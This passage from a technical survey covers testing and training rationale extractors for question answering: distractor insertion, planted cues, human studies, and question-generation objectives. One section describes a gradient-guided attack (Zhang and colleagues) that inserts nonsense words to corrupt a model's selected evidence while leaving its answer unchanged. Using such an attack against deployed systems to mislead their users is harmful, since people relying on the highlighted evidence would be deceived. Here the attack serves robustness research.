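In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross et al. (2022) found similarly mixed results for models trained to give rationales along with their answers. They found that this training can make models less robust, and that the effect depends on the model's family and size and on what the rationales contain.

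The reviews gave more extreme results in both directions:

| Model | Beer, appearance | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 93.8 → 59.5 | 99.5 → 79.3 |
| Information bottleneck | 93.8 → 88.0 | 94.0 → 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 95.4 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The extractors mostly left the distractor out on beer reviews, but they did far worse than the full-text model on hotel reviews, where SPECTRA ended close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Chen and colleagues traced this to the distractor's wording. When they inserted a sentence calling the reviewer's car "dirty" or "clean", the information-bottleneck extractor selected the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for "old" or "new". In the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5 per cent of the time. The hotel selector had evidently learned to select words about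 cleanliness regardless of what they described.

The extractor selected only 18.4 per cent of the inserted words in the hotel reviews, but in a sentence as short as "My car is very filthy", that can be the one word that changes the answer. The predictor then receives that word among a few selected words, while a full-text model receives it with all the praise in the review. This probably explains why selecting words made matters worse here. Developers of word-level extractors should therefore record which inserted words the extractor selects, as well as how many.

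The distractor's position also matters. On SQuAD, a distractor at the end of the passage lowered the information-bottleneck extractor's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, and one at the start lowered it to 40.9, so a test that placed distractors only at the end would have missed most of the drop. The extractor also kept about 70 per cent of the sentences on SQuAD, which left it little room to reject anything.

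Chen and colleagues then trained the selectors to reject two random Wikipedia sentences added to each training passage. On FEVER, the information-bottleneck extractor selected 9 per cent of distractors, down from 56 per cent, and its accuracy after insertion rose from 82.6 to 87.0. This training helps with inserted text, but it makes the test less informative about shortcuts in the dataset. S3 belongs to the ferry passage, so a selector could learn to reject inserted sentences and still choose S3.

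A distractor can test for a particular cue only if it contains that cue. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the word "officially" to answer yes could take passages for which the answer is no and insert an irrelevant sentence such as "The timetable was officially printed in blue." The same sentence without "officially" serves as a control. If the selector picks the version with "officially" much more often, and the answer changes to yes, the model is following the word.

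### Changing the evidence without changing the answer

Distractor tests check for wrong answers, so they can miss cases where the answer stays the same but the selected evidence gets worse. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for such cases. It inserts five groups of five words at fixed places in every passage, using the same words throughout a dataset. The attack starts with a meaningless string and uses the model's gradients to find replacement words that change the selection as much as possible while keeping the predicted answer the same. One version pushes the selector away from its original choice, and the other pulls it towards the inserted words.

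The inserted text is usually nonsense, such as "yet coincidentally first as given". Zhang and colleagues compared it with Chen and colleagues' handwritten distractors by running both against SPECTRA on beer reviews:

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Overlap with human rationale | Inserted words selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten distractor | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 | 15% |
| Words found by the search | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51% |

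The handwritten sentence changed many answers but hardly affected the overlap with the human rationale. The searched words changed few answers but had a large effect on the overlap, which a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed.

They ran 200 tests across five extractors and five datasets and found that every kind of extractor was vulnerable. For six combinations of extractor and dataset, they counted how many of the affected selections had moved to spurious or meaningless text, and found shares from 42.6 to 68.4 per cent. With the information-bottleneck extractor on MultiRC, 42.6 per cent of the affected selections had moved to spurious text, which is associated with the answer but irrelevant to it. With SPECTRA on FEVER, 60.7 per cent had moved to meaningless text such as punctuation. Each figure covers one extractor and only the examples that the attack affected, so neither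 is a failure rate for the dataset.

The attack often adds words to the selection more than it replaces those already there. In the beer experiment, SPECTRA still selected 58 per cent of the words it had chosen before, and 83 per cent of those that annotators had also marked. Most of the useful evidence still reached the predictor, so it is unsurprising that the answers stayed the same, but a reader would see that evidence mixed with nonsense.

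Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training a model to give robust answers makes its selected evidence robust. They trained Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews and MultiRC, with and without altered passages meant to keep its answers stable under attack. Adding the altered passages did not significantly reduce the damage to the selections, and it increased the damage for one version of the model on film reviews. This is consistent with the training objective, which a predictor can meet by giving the same answer from many different selections. Using BERT or training with human rationales did not protect the selections either.

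For most developers this tests the worst case, because the search needs full access to the model and ordinary passages don't contain strings of unrelated words. The words it found also worked on other extractors, though slightly less well, so an attacker might not need access to the target system. Zhang and colleagues found that words near the end of the document had more effect on film reviews and MultiRC, whereas Chen and colleagues' distractors did more damage at the start, so neither position is a safe default for testing.

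### Planting a cue

All the tests so far leave some doubt about what the model really relies on. A developer can remove that doubt by planting a cue and training the model to use it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a procedure for this to evaluate highlighting methods, which give each word a score for its importance to an ordinary classifier. It has five main steps:

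1. Invent words that never occur in the dataset and a rule linking them to the label.
2. Copy some of the examples, insert the invented words at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new examples whose labels all follow the rule.
5. Check whether the highlighting method ranks the invented words first.

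Step 4 establishes that the cue matters. The model trained with the cue should score close to 100 per cent, which shows that it has learned the rule. The other model should score at chance, which shows that nothing else in those examples predicts the label. In the experiments on film reviews and toxic comments, the models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7 per cent and the others scored 50 per cent.

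Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, a single invented word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another invented word is also present. In the third, the order of two words determines the label. The second and third rules imitate real cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means nothing by itself.

For BERT, the words with the largest gradients were the planted ones at least 99 per cent of the time in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and 87 per cent of the time in the worst. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, found only 29 to 59 per cent of the planted words. For an LSTM, an older type of network, this method found every single-word cue but as few as 35 per cent of the words in a two-word cue. A highlighting method therefore needs testing on the kind of model and cue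 it will be used for.

This also affects how to read Ramnath and colleagues' results. They used integrated gradients starting from a blank input. When Bastings and colleagues tested a similar setting on BERT, it found only 29 to 59 per cent of the planted words. The tasks and some details differ, but part of the gap between BERT's rationales and people's may have come from the highlighting method.

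To adapt the procedure to an extractor that answers questions, the developer would need to put the cue in a sentence outside the human rationale, so that it is clear which of the two the selector chose. If the system follows the rule almost perfectly and selects the planted sentence, its rationale correctly reveals the shortcut. If it follows the rule without selecting that sentence, the selector must be encoding the answer in its choice of text.

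Selecting the cue is the right result in that test, because the model has no other way to predict the labels. To compare how well two training methods resist a shortcut, the developer should keep the true labels and plant a cue that only usually agrees with them. A good extractor then leaves the cue out. Chang and colleagues' punctuation experiment used this design.

Tests with planted cues are limited because invented words are unusually easy to learn, and a selector that ignores them may still follow a subtler cue already in the data. Bastings and colleagues also tested only binary classification of English text, with no questions, and reported a single run of each model.

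### Asking people to judge the answers

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether highlighted evidence helps people decide if an answer is right. They chose 470 QuoRef questions on which three versions of their system agreed, and the shared answer was correct for half of the questions and incorrect for the other half. Every participant saw the question, the full passage and the answer. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the selected evidence highlighted, and a third saw both the highlighting and the notes in square brackets. Each question received 18 judgements in each condition.

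People took a median of 322 seconds on a set of five questions without highlighting. Highlighting saved about 21 seconds, and highlighting with notes saved about 36. Highlighting alone also multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.27, which would raise an accuracy of 70 per cent to about 75 per cent. Highlighting with notes multiplied the odds by about 1.17. The differences between the two methods in time saved and in accuracy were not statistically significant.

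These benefits are modest but real, and they come from a system whose selections usually supported its answers. The study doesn't show how people respond to a misleading selection. Participants judged only the answer, not the evidence, and they could check the full passage. Someone who saw S3 highlighted and accepted "yes" would have counted as accurate, even if the highlighting had convinced them for the wrong reason.

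A study of shortcuts should include correct answers with poor evidence. It should also include wrong answers with convincing evidence, since these are the cases where highlighting could do harm. Participants should judge whether the selected text establishes the answer before they see the rest of the passage.

### A test protocol

For an extractor that answers yes/no questions or checks claims, a developer could run the tests in this order:

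1. Measure accuracy, rationale F1 and accuracy from the question alone on the same passages.
2. Have someone read about 100 selections that led to correct answers but don't overlap with the human rationale. With a sample of that size, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points.
3. Insert an irrelevant sentence, a distractor based on the question and a sentence containing any suspected cue, each in a separate copy of the passage. Try the start, middle and end, and record both the answer and the selection.
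4. Remove the suspected cue from the original passage without changing its meaning, and run the whole system again.
5. If the aim is to compare training methods, retrain each with a planted cue, using several random seeds.
6. If people will rely on the evidence, test it with people, including cases in which it is misleading.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High accuracy and low F1, but readers can answer from the selection | The annotators missed valid evidence |
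| High accuracy and low F1, and readers cannot answer from the selection | A shortcut or a code, or the question alone is enough |
| High F1, but the selector often picks the distractor and the answer changes | The selector matches wording |
| The selector picks the distractor but the answer stays correct | The predictor discounts the distractor, or doesn't need the passage |
| The answer changes although the distractor stays out of the selection | The distractor displaced real evidence, or the selector is passing on a code |
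| The selection changes but the answer does not | Several selections are sufficient, or the answer depends little on the selected text |
| Removing the suspected cue lowers the probability of the answer across many passages | The model relies on the cue |
| The system follows a planted cue without selecting it | The selector is encoding the answer |

The second and fourth rows are ambiguous without the question-only score from step 1.

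## Models trained to generate the question

A developer who finds a shortcut through testing can change the training objective. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, proposed a model that learns to predict the question, one word at a time, from the passage and the correct answer. The model therefore has to account for the whole question as well as answer it. A single cue that predicts the answer is rarely enough to predict every word of the question. Dua and colleagues later used the same idea to choose pairs of passages for multi-hop questions.

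### Why the loss does not saturate

Lewis and Fan give the example of a photograph with the question "What colour is the grass?" A model trained only to answer can memorise "green" without using the picture and learn almost nothing more from the example. A model trained to generate the question will have a high loss on the word "grass" until it connects the word with something in the picture.

One of their SQuAD examples asks which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had been changed to accommodate the Mexican authorities. The passage names only one producer, Michael G. Wilson, so the words "which Bond producer" are enough to find the answer. To predict the rest of the question, a model has to connect "would not confirm" with Wilson's denial and "changed" with "altered".

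For a passage c, a question q and a correct answer a, the loss is:

loss = −log p(a | c) − log p(q | a, c)

The first term trains a prior over answers, which never sees the question. The second trains the question generator, and is a sum over the words of the question:

−log p(q | a, c) = −Σₜ log p(qₜ | a, c, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

An answer-only loss can fall almost to zero, because most questions have one correct answer. The question loss stays higher because the writer could have asked many other questions with the same answer. In the ferry example, if the generator gives "ice" a probability of 0.01 before it learns to connect the word with S2, that word alone adds 4.61 to the loss. Raising its probability to 0.2 would reduce the loss by 3.00. An answer-only model that already gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 can reduce its loss by only another 0.11.

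Some of this extra training signal comes from common phrasing, such as "many" following "how", which a model can learn to predict without reading the passage.

A shortcut can also survive in the prior, p(a | c), which learns links between the passage and the answer, such as the one between "officially" and "yes". If the prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the model will answer "no" only when the question is more than nine times as likely under "no" as under "yes". Because the loss is split in two, a developer can at least inspect the prior for this kind of shortcut and perhaps flatten the prior.

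Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, point out another weakness, this time in image classifiers that predict the image from its class. With C equally common classes, ignoring the class increases a model's loss by only log C, which is tiny compared with the loss for a whole image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their basic model classified 56.8 per cent of the images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2 per cent.

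The same calculation applies to questions. If yes and no are equally likely, knowing the answer can reduce the loss on the whole question by at most log 2, or 0.69, on average. For a span task with 250 equally likely candidates, the limit is log 250, or 5.52. Generating the question should therefore help more in identifying the correct answer in span tasks than in yes/no tasks. Lewis and Fan's experiments on text all use SQuAD, which is a span task.

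### Answering with Bayes' rule

At test time, the model has the question and needs the answer, so Lewis and Fan reverse the prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(a | q, c) = p(q | a, c) p(a | c) / p(q | c)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the model returns the answer with the highest p(q | a, c) p(a | c). To do this, it must score the whole question separately for each candidate. To limit computation, the model first ranks all spans of up to 30 words by the prior, p(a | c), and then runs the question generator on only the top 250. These include a correct answer for more than 98.5 per cent of the validation questions. Cutting the list to 100 lowers F1 only from 83.7 to 83.1, but cutting it to 10 lowers F1 to 61.4.

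The generator marks the candidate answer in the passage and attends to different parts of the passage as it predicts each word of the question. It can take a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the passage. It assigns each question word a probability under each candidate, so a developer can see which words are improbable given a wrong answer.

During generative training, the model sees only correct pairs of questions and answers. It can therefore become good at predicting typical questions while making little use of the answer, as Fetaya and colleagues' argument would suggest. Lewis and Fan correct this by fine-tuning the model against wrong answers:

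fine-tuning loss = −log [ p(q | a, c) p(a | c) / Σ p(q | a′, c) p(a′ | c) ]

The sum runs over the 100 answers a′ that the prior ranks highest. This loss rewards the model for making the question more likely under the correct answer than under the others. It can saturate like any other answer loss, so the finished system is only partly generative. Removing parts of the system gave these results on ordinary SQuAD:

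| Version | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| No fine-tuning | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuning loss only | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| No copying from the passage | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| Answer prior only | 13.4 | 16.1 |

Lewis and Fan conclude that generative training establishes relationships that the fine-tuning loss alone does not find. Their results fit that view, but they built the network to generate questions, so its F1 of 72.2 with only the fine-tuning loss is a poor guide to what answer-only training can achieve. BiDAF, which was designed to answer directly, reached 77.3, and the best single model they list reached 86.3.

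### Biased training data

Lewis and Fan tested shortcuts most directly on deliberately biased subsets of SQuAD. The training questions all had a number, a date or a person as the answer, and each passage contained only one item of that type, so a model could always find the answer by its type alone. The validation passages contained several items of the right type, so this shortcut no longer identified the answer. Each training and validation set had about 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. QANet is another network trained to answer directly.

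| Model or rule | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of the right type | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| BiDAF | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Answer prior only | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| Full generative system | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

BiDAF and QANet did little better than a rule that ignores the question. The answer prior, which also ignores the question, matched or beat BiDAF on all three sets. The full system scored 23 to 25 points higher than the better of the two answer-only networks on every set, even though its training questions had the same shortcut.

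Some of this gap may arise because the generative system used word representations from language models trained on a large collection of Wikipedia text, while the original BiDAF had no such language model. Those representations are a considerable advantage with only 1,000 training questions. A fairer comparison would train the same network on the biased questions with the answer loss alone, but Lewis and Fan report that version only for ordinary SQuAD. The gap is still large enough that the generative loss probably explains part of it.

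In an experiment closer to evidence selection, Lewis and Fan trained their model on single paragraphs and tested it on whole Wikipedia articles, where it had to find the right paragraph as well as the answer. It reached an F1 of 78.4. Weaver, an answer-only model, scored 69.7 after training on single paragraphs and 75.9 after training on whole articles. The generative model was never trained to reject wrong paragraphs, but it still gives the question a low likelihood when a paragraph explains it badly.

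### Distractor sentences

The results were much less impressive on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. Lewis and Fan's model scored 83.7 F1 on ordinary SQuAD but only 47.3 on AddSent, which uses the most damaging distractor for each question. That was 0.7 points above the best earlier model in their comparison, which scored 46.6. With one distractor chosen at random, Lewis and Fan's model scored 57.8 and the best earlier model 56.0, a lead of 1.8 points. The lead of up to 2.1 points that Lewis and Fan report is over QANet.

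Jia and Liang's method of building distractors probably explains the small gain. A distractor starts as an altered copy of the question, so it contains most of the question's words. In Lewis and Fan's example, the question is about falling objects on Earth and the distractor is about Mars, so the word "Earth" distinguishes the two answers.

Suppose one word in a ten-word question determines which answer is correct. A model gives that word a probability of 0.30 given the true answer and 0.03 given a distractor, which puts the true answer ahead by 2.30 in log likelihood. If each of the other nine words has a probability of 0.35 given the true answer and 0.50 given the distractor, the distractor gains 3.21 and the model chooses it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can score every word of the question and still choose the wrong answer. Question likelihood combines the probabilities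 of all the words, so a close match on most of them can outweigh a clear mismatch on the one that matters.

Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, kept the requirement that the passage support every part of the question, but dropped the question generator. They split the question and passage into actions and the people, things, times and places involved. Their model matches each part of the question to a part of the passage, keeping neighbouring parts close together, and adds up the scores of the matches. The model can choose a distractor about the "Champ Bowl" for a question about Super Bowl 50 only by explicitly matching those two names, so a developer can see the mistake and forbid such matches.

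This model scored an F1 of 50.5 on altered AddSent examples, and an ordinary BERT model scored 39.2. These scores cover only questions with a word such as "who" or "when", so they are not comparable with Lewis and Fan's. On ordinary SQuAD, the model scored 84.5 and BERT scored 87.8. A version that matched each part independently scored 46.8 on the altered examples, so most of the gain over BERT did not depend on requiring the parts to fit together.

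Stronger pretraining has since helped with these distractors too. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained the language model ELECTRA-base only to answer SQuAD questions. It gave exactly the right answer to 68.9 per cent of AddSent examples and 85.5 per cent of ordinary questions. Their version of AddSent has about 3,560 examples instead of 1,000 questions, so the result is not directly comparable with Lewis and Fan's 47.3. Even so, Lewis and Fan's small lead from 2018 is no longer a strong argument for generating questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also reached scores near 90 per cent by training on AddSent examples, but this can teach a model to recognise that style of distractor.

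### Later tests of the argument

Researchers have studied the saturation argument more closely in classification, where the input is simpler. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses a simplified network that learns to separate two classes using two related features. It proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper proposes penalising the network's raw outputs to discourage very confident predictions, so generating the input is not the only way to counter saturation. It also notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the stronger feature is reliable in the test data as well.

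Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured gradients during training on tasks including CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The minority examples in this dataset are groups of comments that break the correlations found in most of the data. When a model was trained to predict the label, the gradient from majority examples quickly disappeared, but when a model was trained to predict the comment from its label, the gradient stayed similar in size for majority and minority examples and rose slightly.

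They then trained the same network in three ways and measured accuracy over all comments and in the group where each model did worst:

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Predict the text and then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Predict the text from the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The model in the middle row had to predict every word of the comment without being given the label, and its performance on its worst group did not improve. Extra text prediction is evidently not enough. By analogy, a question-generation term added to a question-answering model has to make the question depend on the answer or the evidence. Otherwise, the model can learn to write plausible questions while still relying on its shortcut.

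The large gain in the last row came with a drop of nearly 12 points in overall accuracy. The gain also depends on which model is used for comparison. A different kind of network trained to predict the label, with equal numbers of examples from each class, reached 58.1 per cent in its worst group and 90.1 per cent overall. In artificial data, Li and colleagues also found that a generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one when the genuine feature predicted the label unreliably, whether or not the data changed. A generative loss favours features that agree consistently with the label, which helps only if the real evidence is more consistent than the cue.

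Model size and the amount of training data also matter. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets. With 12-layer networks, generative models did better than ordinary classifiers when training data was scarce. They had no such advantage with one-layer networks, where only the ordinary classifiers kept improving as the data grew.

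Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, applied the idea to GPT-2, mostly with 16 labelled examples per task. They scored each label by how likely the text was given that label, whereas direct methods score how likely the label is given the text. With examples in the prompt and no further training, the best method of this kind beat the best direct method by 3.1 points on average, and by 7.2 points in the worst case across different wordings and examples. This shows that the method is more stable, but they did not test it against planted shortcuts.

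A question generator can also learn a shortcut, such as copying words from the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, examined four generators trained on SQuAD and found that all of them repeated more of the passage's words than the human questions did. One passage describes the iPod's reputation as an entertainment device and its adoption by businesses. A person asked, "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" A generator produced a question about what kind of device the iPod "has been accepted as", a phrase taken from the passage. In the human question, 29 per cent of the words appear in the passage, compared with 64 per cent in the generated one.

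A generator that often reuses words from the passage will tend to give a high likelihood to questions that share words with the passage, so scoring evidence by question likelihood can bring back the word-overlap shortcut. Lewis and Fan's system may be particularly prone to this because it copies words from the passage, and they replaced some question words with similar words from the passage to make copying easier.

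### Choosing a pair of passages

Dua and colleagues used question likelihood to choose evidence for HotpotQA. With ten paragraphs per question, there are 45 possible pairs. An ordinary selector reads the question with the paragraphs and estimates which pair is relevant. Dua and colleagues' selector chooses the pair with the highest value of:

p(q | pair) × p(pair)

p(q | pair) is the probability of generating the question from the two passages. The prior p(pair) estimates how well the passages belong together, without using the question. A separate model then answers the question from the chosen pair, so any answering model can be used for that step.

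Training uses the correct pair, which HotpotQA supplies, and randomly chosen wrong pairs. It raises the prior for the correct pair relative to all others, and it also maximises:

Σₜ log p(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁, correct pair) + Σ over wrong pairs Σₜ log(1 − p(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁, wrong pair))

The second part penalises the generator for giving the question's words a high probability when it is given the wrong pair of passages, even if the words are obvious from grammar. If the generator gives "the" a probability of 0.9 for a wrong pair, the penalty for that word is 2.30. After such training, p(q | pair) is more a learned score for how well the passages match the question than an ordinary language model's probability.

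In one test example, the generator had to combine an article on the Vermont Catamounts football team with one on the America East Conference, in which the team plays. It produced a question about what the team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. The question was close to the one a person had written, and it did not name the conference that links the articles. The generator can therefore produce genuine multi-hop questions, at least in the examples that Dua and colleagues print.

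The selectors used T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, and a larger T5 model found the answers. The adversarial set is Jiang and Bansal's, which adds misleading documents.

| Selector | Correct pair: ordinary | Correct pair: adversarial | Answer F1: ordinary | Answer F1: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 91.4 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| Question likelihood | 97.5 | 96.3 | 81.9 | 80.1 |

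On the adversarial set, the new selector chose correctly 96.3 per cent of the time, against 91.4 for the ordinary selector. Elsewhere the paper lists 96.3 for both, but its text describes a fall of about 4 points for the ordinary selector, which matches the 91.4 in this table. The answering model scores 83.5 on the ordinary questions when it is always given the correct pair, so a better selector could add little there. On WikiHop, accuracy rose only from 96.8 to 97.2 per cent.

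The gain on HotpotQA may not come entirely from generating the question. In the example with the added Dartmouth document, the prior could reject the false pair without using the question, because the article about the basketball team has nothing to do with Dartmouth. Dua and colleagues give no score for the prior alone. Training against wrong pairs may also have helped independently.

The larger limitation is that both selectors learned from pairs already marked as correct. The experiment shows that question likelihood can make a supervised selector more robust, but not that it can be used to find evidence nobody has marked, as an extractor trained only on questions and answers would have to do.

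The method also needs much more computation as the number of passages grows, because ten passages form 45 pairs but 100 form 4,950. Dua and colleagues suggest first narrowing the list with a selector that needs less computation. They also warn that the method may not suit questions that need more than two passages or more than one linking entity. Misleading text could still hurt larger language models' performance on such questions in 2024. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4's F1 fell by 14 points when four plausible but misleading paragraphs were added.

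### Choosing sentences instead

Rationale extractors usually select sentences, and at this task a model trained to generate the question did worse than an ordinary selector. Dua and colleagues trained the ordinary selector to judge directly whether each sentence was relevant, and the question generator to choose a set of sentences and generate the question from it. They scored both by whether they found the right passages. The ordinary selector was right 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the question generator. On the adversarial set, the scores were 90.9 and 89.2 per cent.

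The generative selector lost only 1.4 points on the adversarial set, while the ordinary one lost 6.7. This is some evidence that the generative selector depended less on misleading cues, but its accuracy was so much lower to begin with that it was still less accurate than the ordinary one.

Dua and colleagues attribute the poor result to the number of possible selections. If each of the ten paragraphs had four sentences, there would be 45 pairs of paragraphs but about 1.1 trillion sets of sentences. The model has to search these sets using an approximation that makes the choice of sentences differentiable.

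Sentences also lose information when separated from their paragraphs. The Vermont article contains the sentence "The team competes in the America East Conference." This sentence states the fact a reader needs, but it doesn't identify the team, so the generator is unlikely to produce a question that mentions Vermont from it alone. The question becomes likely only when the selector adds the sentence that names the team. S1 and S2 present the same difficulty under a length penalty.

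A third version kept the pairs of passages and also learned to mark the relevant sentences while generating the question. It was the most accurate, at 98.1 per cent on ordinary questions and 97.2 per cent on the adversarial set. It beat the passage selector by less than a point on each set, and that gain came from the extra human labels that taught it which sentences to mark, not from question likelihood.

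## Adding question generation to a rationale extractor

Dua and colleagues' selectors learned from marked evidence, but an extractor trained only on questions and answers has none to learn from. In *QUASER*, Ghoshal, Iyer and colleagues (2022) instead require the selected sentences to support reproducing the question as well as the answer. They report the best unsupervised rationale scores of the time on four ERASER datasets. Their co-authors include Paranjape and Lakhotia, who led the papers on the information-bottleneck extractor and FiD-Ex.

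In the ferry example, S3 leads to "yes" through the word "officially", but a reader could hardly guess the question from it because it mentions neither ice nor winter. S1 and S2 together mention the company, its winter service and the ice. A training objective that accounts for how well the question can be guessed from the selected sentences can therefore lead the extractor to choose S1 and S2 over S3. The derivation below gives the general form of such an objective, but QUASER's own equations may differ.

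### The combined objective

The answer-only objective rewards a selection z for making the answer y probable once the predictor has read the question q. The combined objective rewards it for making the question and the answer probable together:

log p(q, y | z) = log p(q | z) + log p(y | z, q)

Since nobody has marked the right selection, training again has to average over possible ones. Let p(z | x) be a prior over selections from the passage x that ignores the question, and let s(z | x, q) be the selector, which reads it. Jensen's inequality then gives:

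log p(q, y | x) ≥ Σ_z s(z | x, q) [log p(y | z, q) + log p(q | z)] − KL(s(z | x, q) ‖ p(z | x))

This is a kind of autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The selector compresses the question into a choice of sentences, and a question generator reconstructs the question from them. The last term keeps the selector close to the prior. If each extra sentence multiplies the prior probability by e^(−λ), this term becomes the usual length penalty plus a bonus for a selector that spreads its probability over several selections. Leaving out the bonus and giving the question term a weight w produces a score for each selection:

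score(z) = log p(y | z, q) + (w / |q|) Σₜ log p(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁, z) − λ × (number of sentences in z)

Here |q| is the number of words in the question. Dividing by it stops long questions from counting for more than short ones.

For the ferry question, suppose the average log-likelihood per question word is −2.8 given S3 and −1.6 given S1 and S2. These values are invented, like the earlier answer probabilities.

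| Selection | Answer term minus length penalty | Question, per word | Score at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | −0.155 | −2.8 | −0.435 |
| S1, S2 | −0.228 | −1.6 | −0.388 |

Without the question term, S3 leads by about 0.07. The question term favours S1 and S2 by 1.2 for each unit of w, so they overtake S3 once w exceeds about 0.06.

The new term also helps when two sentences are useful only together. With the answer-only score, selecting S1 or S2 alone scored −0.481, slightly worse than the −0.478 for selecting nothing, so a selector that changed one sentence at a time could not improve the score by adding either one. But S1 alone makes "winter service" easier to predict. If the question's log-likelihood per word is −3.0 given no text and −2.1 given S1, the scores at w = 0.1 are −0.778 for selecting nothing and −0.691 for selecting S1, so adding S1 is now an improvement. Adding S2 then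 raises the score to −0.388.

Question generation also helps when the predictor can answer from the question alone, because question likelihood can still rank candidate rationales that the answer term cannot. But question likelihood then determines the selection almost by itself, and its errors go uncorrected.

### What the question generator can see

The generator has to read only the selected sentences. If it read the whole passage, it could predict the question equally well whatever the selector chose, so the question term would add the same amount to every score. If it read the whole passage with the selected sentences highlighted, the selection could still affect the score, but the generator could learn to ignore the highlighting.

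A less obvious leak comes from how many extractors encode text. Paranjape and colleagues' selector encodes the question and passage together, so each sentence's vector can contain information about the question. A generator given the vector for S3 might produce the word "ice" even though S3 doesn't contain it. The generator should therefore take the selected sentences as plain text and encode them again without the question. It can still use the earlier words of the question to predict each new one, since those words are the same for every selection.

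The selector could also pass on information about the question through its choice of sentences, just as it can for the answer. Suppose it selects the first sentence for questions about causes and the last for questions about dates. A generator trained alongside it could learn this code and predict "because" from an irrelevant opening sentence. A frozen generator, whose parameters stay fixed during training, cannot learn the code.

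Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used a frozen language model as a question generator to train a retriever that searches 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages, in *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever*. For each training question, the retriever fetches up to 32 passages. The generator receives one passage at a time, with an instruction to write a question based on it, and the training procedure records the average log-likelihood it assigns to the real question's words. A softmax turns these averages into target probabilities, and the retriever learns to match them. With the ferry figures, a difference of 1.2 per word would make the target for S1 and S2 about 3.3 times that for S3.

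The training used no answers and no marked passages. For 75.3 per cent of SQuAD questions, at least one of the trained retriever's top 20 passages contained the answer. The figure was 51.3 per cent for the retriever before this training and 71.1 per cent for BM25, a standard keyword search method. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google users, the trained retriever reached 81.6 per cent, while the best supervised system in the comparison reached 86.0 per cent.

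So question likelihood can find relevant text that nobody has marked, which Dua and colleagues' experiment could not show. But the measure is lenient, because it counts a passage as correct if the answer's words occur anywhere in it, even if the passage doesn't support the answer. The generator also gets a 100-word passage with its title, which is much more context than a sentence like S2 provides.

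### Training the selector

For a short passage, a developer can score every selection. A passage of 25 sentences has 325 selections of one or two sentences, and 2,625 if the limit is three. Scoring each one requires running both the predictor and the generator, so for longer passages the developer has to sample selections or approximate the choice.

With sampling, training raises the probability of a selection z in proportion to score(z) − b, its score minus a baseline. The question term makes a good baseline more important, because some questions are hard to predict from any text. An unusual question may average −4 per word even with perfect evidence, while an ordinary one may average −1.5 with poor evidence. The baseline should therefore be the average score of several selections for the same question. If one selection is S3 and the other is S1 and S2 together, that average is about −0.41,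 so training makes the pair more likely and S3 less likely.

The alternative is to make the choice differentiable, as Paranjape and colleagues did because they found sampling unstable. In a common version, the selector gives a sentence probability θ, and training draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

m = σ([log(θ / (1 − θ)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ)

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. If θ = 0.6 and u = 0.5, m is 0.60 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1. Low temperatures therefore push m close to 0 or 1, but they make the gradients less stable. High temperatures create a problem specific to this objective, since a sentence with m = 0.3 is partly visible to the generator and can help it predict the question without being selected. One solution is to round m to 0 or 1 when running the predictor and generator, and to use the unrounded value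 only for the gradient.

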